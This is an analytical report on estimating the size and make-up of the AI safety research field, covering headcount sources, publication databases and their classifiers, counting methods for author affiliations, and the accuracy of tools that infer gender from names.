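80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the 1,100 figure and says it may be an undercount because it covers only organizations that brand their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks but gives no breakdown.

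Part of the difference comes from the definition. 80,000 Hours notes that some of the people it includes do not work specifically on AI systems that seek power. It also estimates the number of people, while McAleese estimates FTEs, so part-time work widens the gap.

Academic work could account for more of it. 80,000 Hours based its 2022 estimate on three calculations. One included a share of academic computer science and gave 580 technical FTEs, while another, adapted from McAleese's list of organizations, gave 267. If the same ratio held in 2025, McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would become about 1,300, and the whole field about 1,800. The ratio is a rough guess, but counting academics differently could more than double the technical total.

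Support staff are another possible source. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 people held complementary roles, twice as many as did the direct work. Adding support staff at the same ratio would raise 1,100 to 3,300. But 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain about its estimate, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. McAleese worked from team pages, which usually list operations staff too, so his total may already include some of these people.

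80,000 Hours' 2026 guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* also suggests that 1,100 is too low. It reports that nearly 1,000 people who have taken part in BlueDot Impact's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only 1,100 full-time jobs, alumni of one course provider would hold about nine in ten of them. Either the field is larger, or the guide counts roles as "AI safety" that McAleese would leave out.

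The guide's other figure is an estimate by two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, that fellowship programs will train about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows in 2026. If each fellow worked full time for 12 weeks, as at MATS, they would contribute about 530 FTEs over the year. McAleese gives MATS only 20 FTEs, which suggests that he counted its staff but not its fellows. Some people attend more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers would be smaller than the 2,300 places.

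The guide still cites McAleese for the size of the field in 2025. It says the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from "a few dozen" full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand. The 2017 figure comes from Benjamin Todd, so the comparison combines real growth with differences in how Todd and McAleese counted. McAleese's own constant-size series has 110 technical FTEs for 2017, several times Todd's figure, though that series overstates the early years.

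### Safety teams at AI companies and in government

OpenAI has the widest gap between estimates. McAleese gives it 15 technical and 10 governance FTEs. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a post in a live blog of the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, has a figure eight times as large. In the post, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, describes the groups involved:

- The safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations.
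- The preparedness team applies OpenAI's framework for severe risks.
- The alignment team helps to train models in line with human values.
- The model policy team writes the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.
- Other teams carry out investigations.

Both figures can be right. Guardrails that stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers are part of AI safety in the broad sense, but they may have little to do with the research McAleese was trying to count. A count limited to the alignment team would be much closer to his. Someone using the figure of 200 to study the field's composition would need to know how many of those people do research, how many write policy and how many investigate misuse.

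In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" across several companies and concluded that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It reports about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them.

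Olson's figure of 373 needs caution because it is a columnist's tally, and Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role. Her 200 for OpenAI may also come from the same source as the figure in the trial, so the two can't be treated as independent confirmation. Still, her estimate helps to gauge how much the companies could add to the field's headcount. McAleese gives the same four companies 105 FTEs, counting both of his tables and nothing for xAI. Replacing his 105 with her 373 would raise his total from about 1,100 to about 1,370. Company staff alone therefore cannot account for a field of several thousand, unless Olson missed a great many of them.

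Company teams also change faster than anyone updates a list. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that nearly half of the company's staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). A team page or spreadsheet from that spring would have been badly out of date by autumn. The departures do not show how many people left AI safety, because some may have moved to other organizations on the same list.

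Outsiders may not know whether a team exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. A compiler who counts by team would have to choose between the two accounts. Counting by task would be safer, since people can keep doing the same work after a reorganization, but companies rarely publish the information this requires.

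For government bodies, McAleese's figures are guesses of the same kind as the rest of his table.

| Government body | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | – | 50 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | 10 |

Together they make up about 12% of his total. The European AI Office is the hardest to classify. It helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, which covers systems ranging from hiring software to the most capable general-purpose models, so counting its full staff would overstate how many people work on AI safety in the narrow sense. The American count may be too low, because the table covers non-technical work and may leave out the center's technical staff. Official payroll figures would show how many people each body employs, but someone would still have to judge how many of them work on severe risks.

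### Field maps, research agendas and Google Scholar labels

Field maps provide the list of organizations that a headcount needs. AISafety.com, a website for people entering the field, publishes a map that groups organizations and projects by what they do. Someone compiling a headcount can use a map to find organizations they have missed, and can compare successive versions to see when new ones appear. But the number of entries is a poor measure of the workforce, because an organization gets one entry whether it has one employee or fifty.

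*AI Watch* records individual people as well as organizations. Rice describes a listing as mostly a sociological sign that a person's position or organization is associated with the AI safety, alignment or existential risk communities and claims to work on the problem. A listing does not mean that the work makes AI safer. The claim is a form of self-identification, but the website's contributors record it, so the people listed do not have to report it.

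80,000 Hours based the lowest of its three calculations in 2022 on the database. A critic had found that the database left out several well-known researchers, many of them MATS mentors, as well as Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its estimate could be too low if organizations were missing, or too high if the database counted people twice or kept those who had left the field.

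Annual reviews of research agendas sort the field by topic instead of employer. A review might group everyone who works on interpretability, whether they are at a company, a university or a nonprofit. This is useful for showing what people study, and it can include academics whom a list of organizations omits. But a researcher who contributes to three agendas may appear three times, so adding up the names under each agenda would inflate the total. Reviewers also find agendas mainly through published work, so they can easily miss unpublished research inside companies.

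Researchers choose the subject labels on their own Google Scholar profiles, which makes it possible to find people without starting from an organization. McAleese found 45 people with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, which he takes as evidence that the field has grown.

The label count grew at least 6.7-fold, while his count of non-technical FTEs grew 5-fold. But a scholar of technology law could have added the label in 2024 because the term had become popular, without changing what she studied. Labels also stay on a profile until its owner removes them. On the other hand, policy staff who write memos and briefings instead of academic papers have little reason to create a profile.

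The labels are more useful for checking a list of organizations. In 2022, about eight of the 45 people did not work at any organization on McAleese's list, so the list had missed roughly one in six. He could repeat the comparison with the 300 profiles from 2025 to estimate how many governance researchers his current list misses. At the same rate, it would miss about 53. The true number is probably higher if, as one reader claimed, work on AI governance has grown rapidly across the social sciences.

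### Location and background

McAleese's tables don't show where people live or what they studied. A compiler could add this from the same team pages and LinkedIn profiles, but would face problems that matter less for a total headcount.

An organization's headquarters is the easiest location to record. Google DeepMind's is in London, so a count by headquarters would put all 30 of its technical FTEs in Britain, although the company also has offices in California. If half of them worked there, the count would put 15 FTEs in the wrong country. Nonprofits with remote staff cause the same error on a smaller scale. A better count would use the city on each person's LinkedIn profile, but people may take months to update it after moving, and some list a large city they don't live in.

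The choice of organizations can distort the geography even more. Only one of the 66 active technical entries is Chinese, a Peking University group with 10 FTEs. That is less than 2% of the total, but a reader had already complained that Chinese groups were missing. An estimate of China's share of the field based on this table would mostly reflect how well English-language searches find Chinese institutes.

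People with more than one affiliation can also be counted twice. When McAleese checked the Leverhulme Centre in 2022, he found 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows, but many also worked elsewhere, so he used a conservative estimate of five. A reader found that one of the five people on the centre's most relevant page was already in the count for another Cambridge centre. The estimate of independent researchers had the same problem. A reader checked eight prominent Alignment Forum authors and found that four or five were already counted under an employer.

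Counting in FTEs can account for shared appointments by splitting each person's time, but a study of the field's composition also needs a count of people. A professor might spend 40% of her time on safety at her university and 20% at a nonprofit, and be listed on both team pages. She is one woman and 0.6 FTE, but adding up the two pages would count her as two women. Senior people are the most likely to hold several posts, so duplicates could give extra weight to the group in which MATS found the fewest women. To avoid this, the compiler has to match names across all the lists before calculating any shares.

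Outdated profiles cause a similar error. LinkedIn's figures for an organization's total staff depend on what members put on their own profiles, so a person who leaves an AI safety nonprofit without updating her profile still counts as staff there. If her new employer's website lists her, a headcount that uses both sources counts her twice. In 2022, McAleese ranked LinkedIn's figures as the least reliable of his four sources, behind complete lists of researchers on organizations' websites, asking people who worked there, and publications, in that order.

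LinkedIn is most useful for education and earlier careers, which job seekers have good reason to list. A compiler could use it to find how many safety researchers have doctorates in computer science, or how many previously worked at a large technology company. It is less useful for finding where people come from. A degree from Delhi suggests that someone may have grown up in India, but a degree from Oxford is weak evidence of origin, and neither establishes nationality. Current location isn't a reliable guide either, since a third of the EA Survey's respondents living in Britain came from another country. Profiles also don't reliably state gender, so a compiler would usually have to infer it from names or photographs.

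Small nonprofits often list everyone by name, but large AI companies rarely publish full lists of their safety teams. If Olson's figure of 373 is right, those companies employ about 27% of the enlarged total of 1,370, and a study based on team pages would leave most of these people out. They may differ from nonprofit staff in age, education and location. However, many of them sign research papers, which usually state where each author works.

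## Author affiliations in published research

Most research papers list each author's institution, so analysts with enough papers can estimate which countries and organizations produce AI safety research without a survey. Papers also include researchers who appear on no team page, such as professors in departments without an AI safety group. But the published tables count papers rather than people, and an affiliation doesn't show where an author comes from.

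### From a paper to a country table

Getting from a collection of papers to a ranking of countries takes five steps:

1. Collect papers from databases or conference proceedings.
2. Decide which ones are about AI safety, usually from the title and abstract.
3. Read each author's affiliation, from a database record or from the paper itself.
4. Match the affiliations to institutions, and the institutions to countries.
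5. Count the papers, with some rule for those that have authors in several countries.

Author affiliations can be hard to determine because database records are often incomplete. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) used the PDFs of papers from two large AI conferences because databases missed some articles and omitted details of others.

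Affiliations are also hard to match to organizations, because employees of the same company may write its name differently. Software has to recognize that "Google", "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research" are the same company, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) *Documentation* of the article database behind its figures. ETO looks up each organization in a public registry that records its country, and uses its own model for those the registry lacks. It still has no country for 28% of the distinct organizations in the database.

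### ETO's country figures

ETO's *Research Almanac*, an online dashboard of research trends, has the best-known country figures for AI safety. It draws on a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, which ETO assembles from five sources, including the preprint server arXiv and the open catalog OpenAlex. Because the same article often appears in several sources, ETO merges records that share, for example, a title and abstract, or a title and year.

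In the Almanac, ETO defines AI safety broadly, as any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment. It excludes research agendas, studies of the field itself, and most work on privacy and public policy.

ETO built a classifier to apply this definition. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, mostly keyword matches, and used them to roughly label those articles and 15,000 others. ETO trained a statistical model on these labels and ran it on the AI articles in its database.

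| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% |
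| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% |

ETO found about 56,000 safety articles, assuming 11,829 articles are 21% of the total. Carnegie Mellon University has the most (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494).

In ETO's test, 73.1% of the articles the classifier labeled as safety were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test set (its recall). If it performs equally well on the whole database, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles are not about safety, about 10,000 safety articles are missing, and the true total is about 51,000. These errors largely cancel in the total, but the country shares are right only if the errors are spread evenly across countries.

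The classifier may perform worse in practice than it did in testing, because ETO took some of its test articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, and precision usually drops when a classifier has to find something rare in a much larger collection. People also find the definition hard to apply. When other researchers at ETO's parent center independently labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time.

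### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in 2026, uses a narrower definition of AI safety and covers far fewer papers. Its compilers collected all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 for the main programs of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model sorted the papers into four categories: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general work on AI capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety category.

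| | ETO's Almanac | AI Safety Research Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Journals, conferences and preprints | Three conferences |
| Period | 2019–2024 | 2019–2026 |
| Fairness and explainability | Included | Separate categories |
| Classifier | Model trained on rough labels | Language model with written instructions |
| Safety papers | About 56,000 | 2,328 |
| Source of affiliations | Database records | Full text of the papers |
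| Groups it counts | Countries, organizations, companies | Safety organizations and funders |

A second study of conference papers gives similar results. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, classifies 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of these, 2,182 met the study's definition of safety, which was again narrow and centered on misalignment, misuse and loss of control.

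| Year | Safety share in the tracker | Safety share in Silva's ten conferences | Safety papers in the tracker | All papers in the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | – | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | – | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% | 744 | 12,249 |
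| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | – | 999 | 11,979 |

The agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it seems because their methods overlap. Both used DeepSeek's language models, gave them very similar sets of four categories and included the same three large conferences. If these models tend to misclassify ordinary interpretability research as safety work, both sets of figures will be too high.

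Silva checked for this by running a sample through a model from another company. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate for safety or ethics. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was an important aim of a candidate paper or only a side note. Raw agreement was 85%, but most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

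κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. One author of the study reviewed the 34 disputed cases and sided with the original model in 29. The step removed 990 of the 3,172 candidate safety papers, so a different judgment about side notes could raise the total by almost half.

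Both datasets are consistent with ETO's estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. ETO counts safety as a share of all AI publications, including applications in fields such as medicine. Safety could be much more common at the three leading conferences than in that wider literature.

### Whole and fractional counting

ETO uses **whole counting**, which gives one full credit to each country with at least one author on a paper. If two researchers at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo write a paper together, the United States and Japan get one credit each. ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac gives this same example. The credits for all countries can add up to more than the number of papers.

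Under **fractional counting**, the countries share a single credit in proportion to their authors. The United States gets 2/3 and Japan 1/3. For a set of papers, country c receives

F(c) = Σ (authors in country c/all authors of the paper)

with the sum taken over the papers.

Now suppose the researcher in Tokyo writes a second paper alone.

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, whole counting | 1 | 1 |
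| First paper, fractional counting | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Both papers, whole counting | 1 | 2 |
| Both papers, fractional counting | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| People | 2 | 1 |

Whole counting favors countries that join many collaborations, and fractional counting favors people who write alone or in small teams. Both favor people who publish often. By either method, Japan has twice as many credits as the United States but half as many researchers. To count people, a compiler has to identify each author across papers, including those who share a name or write their own in different ways.

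ETO credits an article to the country of the institution listed on it, so even a perfect count of authors would not show where they are from. If an American professor moves from Texas to Tokyo, her earlier papers still count for the United States and her later ones count for Japan.

The counting method can also change the apparent balance between companies and universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, using a definition that included problems with products already in use. The companies had an author on 383 of these papers and the universities on 795.

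Strauss and colleagues based most of their analysis on fractional counts because many of the papers had dozens of authors at different institutions. For research on generative AI as a whole, fractional counting reduced the universities' total from 6,104 to 3,578 and the companies' from 2,157 to 1,527, which raised the companies' share from 26% to 30%.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

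ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering a period that starts a year after the previous one. The earliest set is in *The state of global AI safety research*.

| Period | All safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share | American share of top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% | 44% |
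| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 30% |

The first and last periods in the table have four years in common, so the apparent halving of the United States' share in two years could be real only if the change was extremely abrupt.

The database itself probably changed, because the American total fell by about 1,700 articles between the second period and the third when it should have risen. The third period drops 2018 and adds 2024, and the current data show American output 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. If American output grew steadily, the current data contain only about 10,700 American articles for 2018–2023, about 2,800 fewer than ETO's second edition implied. Those articles must have been removed from the database, lost their safety label or lost their American affiliation.

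A possible cause is ETO's October 2025 update to its data sources and the software that matches affiliations to institutions, as listed in its change log. The second edition used data up to 2023, so this update probably came between it and the current table.

Missing affiliations could have a large effect. An article without them stays in ETO's total but may not count for any country. If k is the proportion of articles with a known country and s is the American share among those, then:

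published American share = k × s

With s fixed at 40%, the published share would fall to 30% if k dropped from 100% to 75%, and to 21% if k dropped to 53%, even though no American would have published less.

The current table suggests that k is well below 100%. The ten listed countries have 31,796 credits between them, equal to 57% of all articles. If every article had country information, the credits for all countries would total more than 100%, because an international paper counts once for each country. The other countries would then need more than 24,000 credits. None of them has more than Japan's 931, so it would take about 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan. It is far more likely that many articles have no country recorded.

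OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, has lost affiliation data. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles from commercial publishers. In a September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had an institution listed, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. After OpenAlex released a new version that November, the figure for 2023 articles dropped to 84%. Jahn attributes the losses partly to publishers that don't share affiliations and partly to technical problems at OpenAlex. Journals from Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, were the most affected.

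This can explain only part of the change in ETO's figures. The American share had probably already fallen to 30% before the new version came out, and ETO has four other sources that may fill the gaps. OpenAlex has also repaired some of the damage, and its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that it restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works. A future edition of the Almanac could therefore show the American share rising again for purely technical reasons.

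Some of the decline is probably real. In the current data, which ETO processed the same way for every year, American output grew more slowly than any other top-ten country's. If each country grew steadily, the American share of the ten countries' credits fell from about 49% in 2019 to 32% in 2024, or about 8% a year. At that rate, moving the period forward by two years would have lowered the first edition's 40% to about 34%. The remaining drop of 13 percentage points would come from changes in the data. This is a rough estimate, because affiliations may be missing more often for some countries than for others.

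The same calculation casts doubt on China's apparently constant 12% share. Chinese output more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024, and China's share may have stayed flat only because more articles lacked country data. ETO could resolve this by applying its current methods to all three periods and publishing the number of articles without country data in each year.

### Papers from outside the AI safety community

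To find out how many safety papers come from organizations dedicated to the subject, the tracker's compilers listed safety organizations, training programs and funders, then searched for these names on the first page and in the acknowledgments of each paper. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

The compilers could retrieve the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of these (16%) had a link to a listed organization or funder. About 600 of all the papers since 2019 had such a link, so the proportion for earlier years was roughly a third. On these figures the community's share has halved, though the compilers describe it as "slightly shrinking". The community's output has grown, but much more slowly than everyone else's.

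The researchers call their numbers a lower bound. The search covered only the first part of the acknowledgments, and they estimate that it missed about 10% of the links to organizations. Correcting for this would raise the number of papers with a link from 150 to about 167. They also failed to retrieve 45 papers from 2026, mostly because the titles had changed. Even if all 45 had a link, the total would be 212 of 999 papers, or 21%. A larger uncertainty is how many relevant organizations, particularly university groups, the list leaves out.

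The ranking of organizations depends on whether a paper is credited only to the organization that led it or to every organization whose employees helped write it. Counting only lead organizations, MATS, a fellowship program, ranks first with 48 papers, and Google DeepMind has 42. But Google DeepMind employees helped write 107 papers, OpenAI employees 74, and Anthropic employees 51. Company researchers often advise or join projects that someone else leads, so counting only lead organizations understates their companies' involvement.

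These results matter for surveys of people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community. AE Studio recruited the alignment researchers for its survey through LessWrong and the EA Forum. A graduate student who writes a paper on how to break a chatbot's safeguards may read neither site, have no grant from a safety funder and think of herself as a language researcher. The survey is unlikely to reach her, even though the tracker counts her paper.

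If the field is defined as people who say they work on AI safety, surveys may be right to leave out those who publish on the subject but don't describe their work that way. If it is defined as people who publish on the subject, the surveys could be missing most of them. Suppose the AI safety community supplies 16% of all researchers on the subject, and women are 10% of researchers inside the community and 25% of those outside it. Women would then make up about 23% of all researchers, but even a perfect survey of the community would report 10%.

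The 16% is a share of papers rather than people. Outsiders may write only one safety paper, while people in the community may write several, or publish mainly on websites that the tracker doesn't cover. Links to organizations are also an imperfect measure of who belongs to the community. A university researcher who regularly attends AI safety events counts as an outsider if she has no listed funder, and a company employee with no interest in the movement may count as an insider.

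A survey passed from co-author to co-author might reach some of the outsiders, but probably not those who work on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller traced the links between researchers who had written papers together. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the links stayed the same but the authors' labels were randomly shuffled.

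Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. This claim is weakened by the comparison with shuffled labels, in which the top 1% still lie on 53% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors, not from the division between safety and ethics.

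### Work that papers leave out

Companies do not publish all their safety research, and databases miss some of what they do publish. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues collected their data, so they copied research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They included research blog posts but excluded product promotions and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

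The omission may affect ETO's list of companies with the most safety articles. The list includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The broad definition of AI safety contributes to this, because it includes research on reliable industrial systems.

The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, reports and blog posts, though its compilers acknowledge that much AI safety research appears in these forms. Policy analysts who write only reports are therefore missing from the tracker, and probably from the Almanac too.

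Silva found that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) mainly concerned AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Silva contrasts this with the prominence of catastrophic risks in the field's public arguments. But the study excludes preprints and industry reports, where researchers may publish much of this work. A count of authors from conference papers could therefore miss many of the people whose work best fits the narrow definition of AI safety.

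The study's main finding is that none of the safety abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva argues that under the narrow definition, harm to these communities counts as a matter of bias instead of safety. The study's rules assigned most research on bias to ethics, so the method itself created part of this separation. The study also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of their category, and found that only 3 of 254 papers on race described racial harm in terms of safety. These findings describe the subjects of papers and don't show the race of their authors.

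ETO omits articles published only in Chinese, and this will be hard to correct because it has lost access to many Chinese sources it once used.

Papers also don't list their authors' gender. Anyone who wants to know the share of women has to ask the authors or estimate it from their names.

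## Inferring gender and ethnicity from names

Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex, three of the main databases of research papers, have no verified field for gender (Wang, Cervantez et al., 2026, *The Legibility Gap*). Staff pages usually give a name, a job title and perhaps a photograph, but only some biographies include pronouns.

*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* compares estimates based on names with surveys and with records held by employers and immigration authorities. Surveys show how people identify themselves, but not everyone in the British dataset could be surveyed. Researchers cannot freely republish the employer and immigration records or consistently link them to publications.

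### From a first name to a probability

Most of the tools work in roughly the same way, which Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) explain in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*:

1. Take the author's first name. If the paper gives only an initial, the method fails.
2. Look the name up in records of people whose gender is known, such as US baby-name registrations or social media profiles.
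3. Calculate the proportion of women among the people with that name. If 77% of the Leslies in the records are women, a new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman.
4. Apply a cutoff. With the common default of 50%, the tool labels every Leslie a woman. With a cutoff of 90%, it labels none of them.
5. Drop the names that miss the cutoff, or skip the cutoff and use the probabilities as weights, so that each Leslie counts as 0.77 of a woman and 0.23 of a man.

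If 77% of the people named Leslie in name records are women, labeling each person with the name's more common gender counts 100 Leslies as 100 women, while weighting each person by that percentage counts 77. Weighting is therefore better for estimating a total, provided that the people under study resemble those in the records, which they often don't. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Even within one country and profession, the gender balance can vary greatly. Women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology.

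Inferring gender from names can overcount women in a field with few of them. If the records contain equal numbers of men and women, and 77% of the people called Leslie are women, then a woman is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, times as likely as a man to be called Leslie. If women make up only 20% of AI safety researchers, the odds that a Leslie in the field is a woman are 3.35 × 0.2/0.8, or about 0.84, which is a probability of 46%. Counting each Leslie in the field as 0.77 of a woman would therefore be too high.

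Among commercial tools, NamSor infers gender from both the first name and the surname, so it can classify Andrea Schmidt as probably a woman and Andrea Bocelli as probably a man. Genderize.io and Gender API use the first name and, optionally, a country.

### How often the tools are wrong

*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) tested five tools on the names of scientific authors. Of the 7,076 names collected, it scored the tools on the 5,779 whose owners had a known gender. About a third of these people were women. The last two columns of the table count both wrong and missing labels as failures.

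| Tool | Names left unclassified | Wrong labels among classified names | Failures, European names | Failures, Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| NamSor | 8.9% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 34.6% |
| genderize.io | 9.7% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 32.8% |
| NameAPI | 15.0% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 37.7% |
| gender-guesser | 20.1% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 51.7% |

A tool can look accurate because it classifies only the easy names. The free program gender-guesser mislabeled the fewest names but left a fifth of the names unclassified. An error rate for one of these tools should therefore come with the share of names it left unclassified.

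The tools change as their owners update them. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) reran the same 5,779 names. Genderize.io got 92.5% right, up from 86% in 2018, and Gender API got 92.8%, up from 92%. The 2018 percentages are calculated from the original counts; the paper gives lower figures for that year, which do not match those counts. On another set of names, genderize.io was right for only 72% of those with accents or other marks, compared with 99.5% for Gender API. A compiler therefore needs to record the date of the search and how the names were spelled.

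In the 2018 test, "known gender" mostly meant that someone had looked the author up online and found a pronoun, title or photograph. Lockhart and colleagues instead emailed everyone with a listed address who had recently published in sociology, economics or communication journals and asked their gender, and 19,924 people (14%) answered. Genderize.io mislabeled 4.6% of those it classified and was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men, which implies error rates of about 2% for men and 7% for women. The rate was 43% for Chinese women and 13% for Chinese men.

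Marathon results also provide self-reported gender, along with nationality. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested inference tools on 11,999 finishers from seven races, half of them women. Without information about the runner's country, NamSor failed for 4.8% of them, genderize.io for 8.0% and Gender API for 8.7%. The sample includes 137 nationalities, which makes it useful even though runners are not researchers. NamSor's failure rate was 0.4% for Europeans and 12.8% for Asians.

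Language models can also guess gender from a name. *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names* (Domínguez-Díaz, Goyanes and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with NamSor and Gender API. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) cites that study as evidence that leading language models have the lowest error rates. In its own test on 300 political science authors, three language models and two older tools were each right about 97% to 98% of the time when they gave an answer. The language models' main advantage was that they gave an answer for more authors. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, classified 45 authors whom genderize.io could not.

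### Chinese and Korean names

The Chinese names 张伟 and 张薇 sound different, and Mandarin speakers recognize the first as masculine and the second as feminine, but both become Zhang Wei in the Latin alphabet. English-language databases contain only the romanized form, so no tool can recover the difference from the name alone. Sebo and colleagues add that many Chinese and other East Asian given names are gender-neutral even before romanization and have no ending that marks gender.

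In Wang and colleagues' study of 4.5 million scientists, gender-guesser found a gender for about 90% of Italian, English and German names, but only about 10% of Chinese, Korean, Thai and Indonesian ones. In a test on marathon runners, NamSor assigned everyone a gender but was wrong for 23% of Chinese runners and 11% of South Koreans. Names in other languages also cause errors, though less often. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), genderize.io and NamSor disagreed on 13% of Persian names, compared with 3.5% of English ones.

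Pipal and colleagues tested whether language models could infer gender better, using 10,000 romanized Chinese given names from records of company shareholders. They deliberately chose many ambiguous names, so even someone who always guessed the more common gender for each name would be right for only 79.7% of the people.

| Tool | Names classified | Agreement with the name's more common gender |
|---|---|---|
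| genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% |

Much of the models' apparent advantage over genderize.io comes from leaving hard names unclassified. On the 735 names that both Claude Haiku and genderize.io classified, both scored 85.4%. Gemini still led by about seven points on the names that both it and genderize.io classified. Newer models may recognize more names, but they cannot determine a person's gender from a name that men and women use equally often.

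Some large studies leave out East Asian names. A strict confidence cutoff has a similar effect. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's labels with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but this excluded about a fifth of the runners, disproportionately Asians.

Suppose a field has 1,000 authors, including 200 women. Of the 300 authors with Chinese or Korean names, 90 are women, as are 110 of the other 700. A tool that never mislabels anyone classifies 10% of the authors with Chinese or Korean names and 90% of the rest, with the same rates for men and women within each group.

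| | All authors | Women | Classified authors | Classified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese or Korean names | 300 | 90 | 30 | 9 |
| Other names | 700 | 110 | 630 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 660 | 108 (16.4%) |

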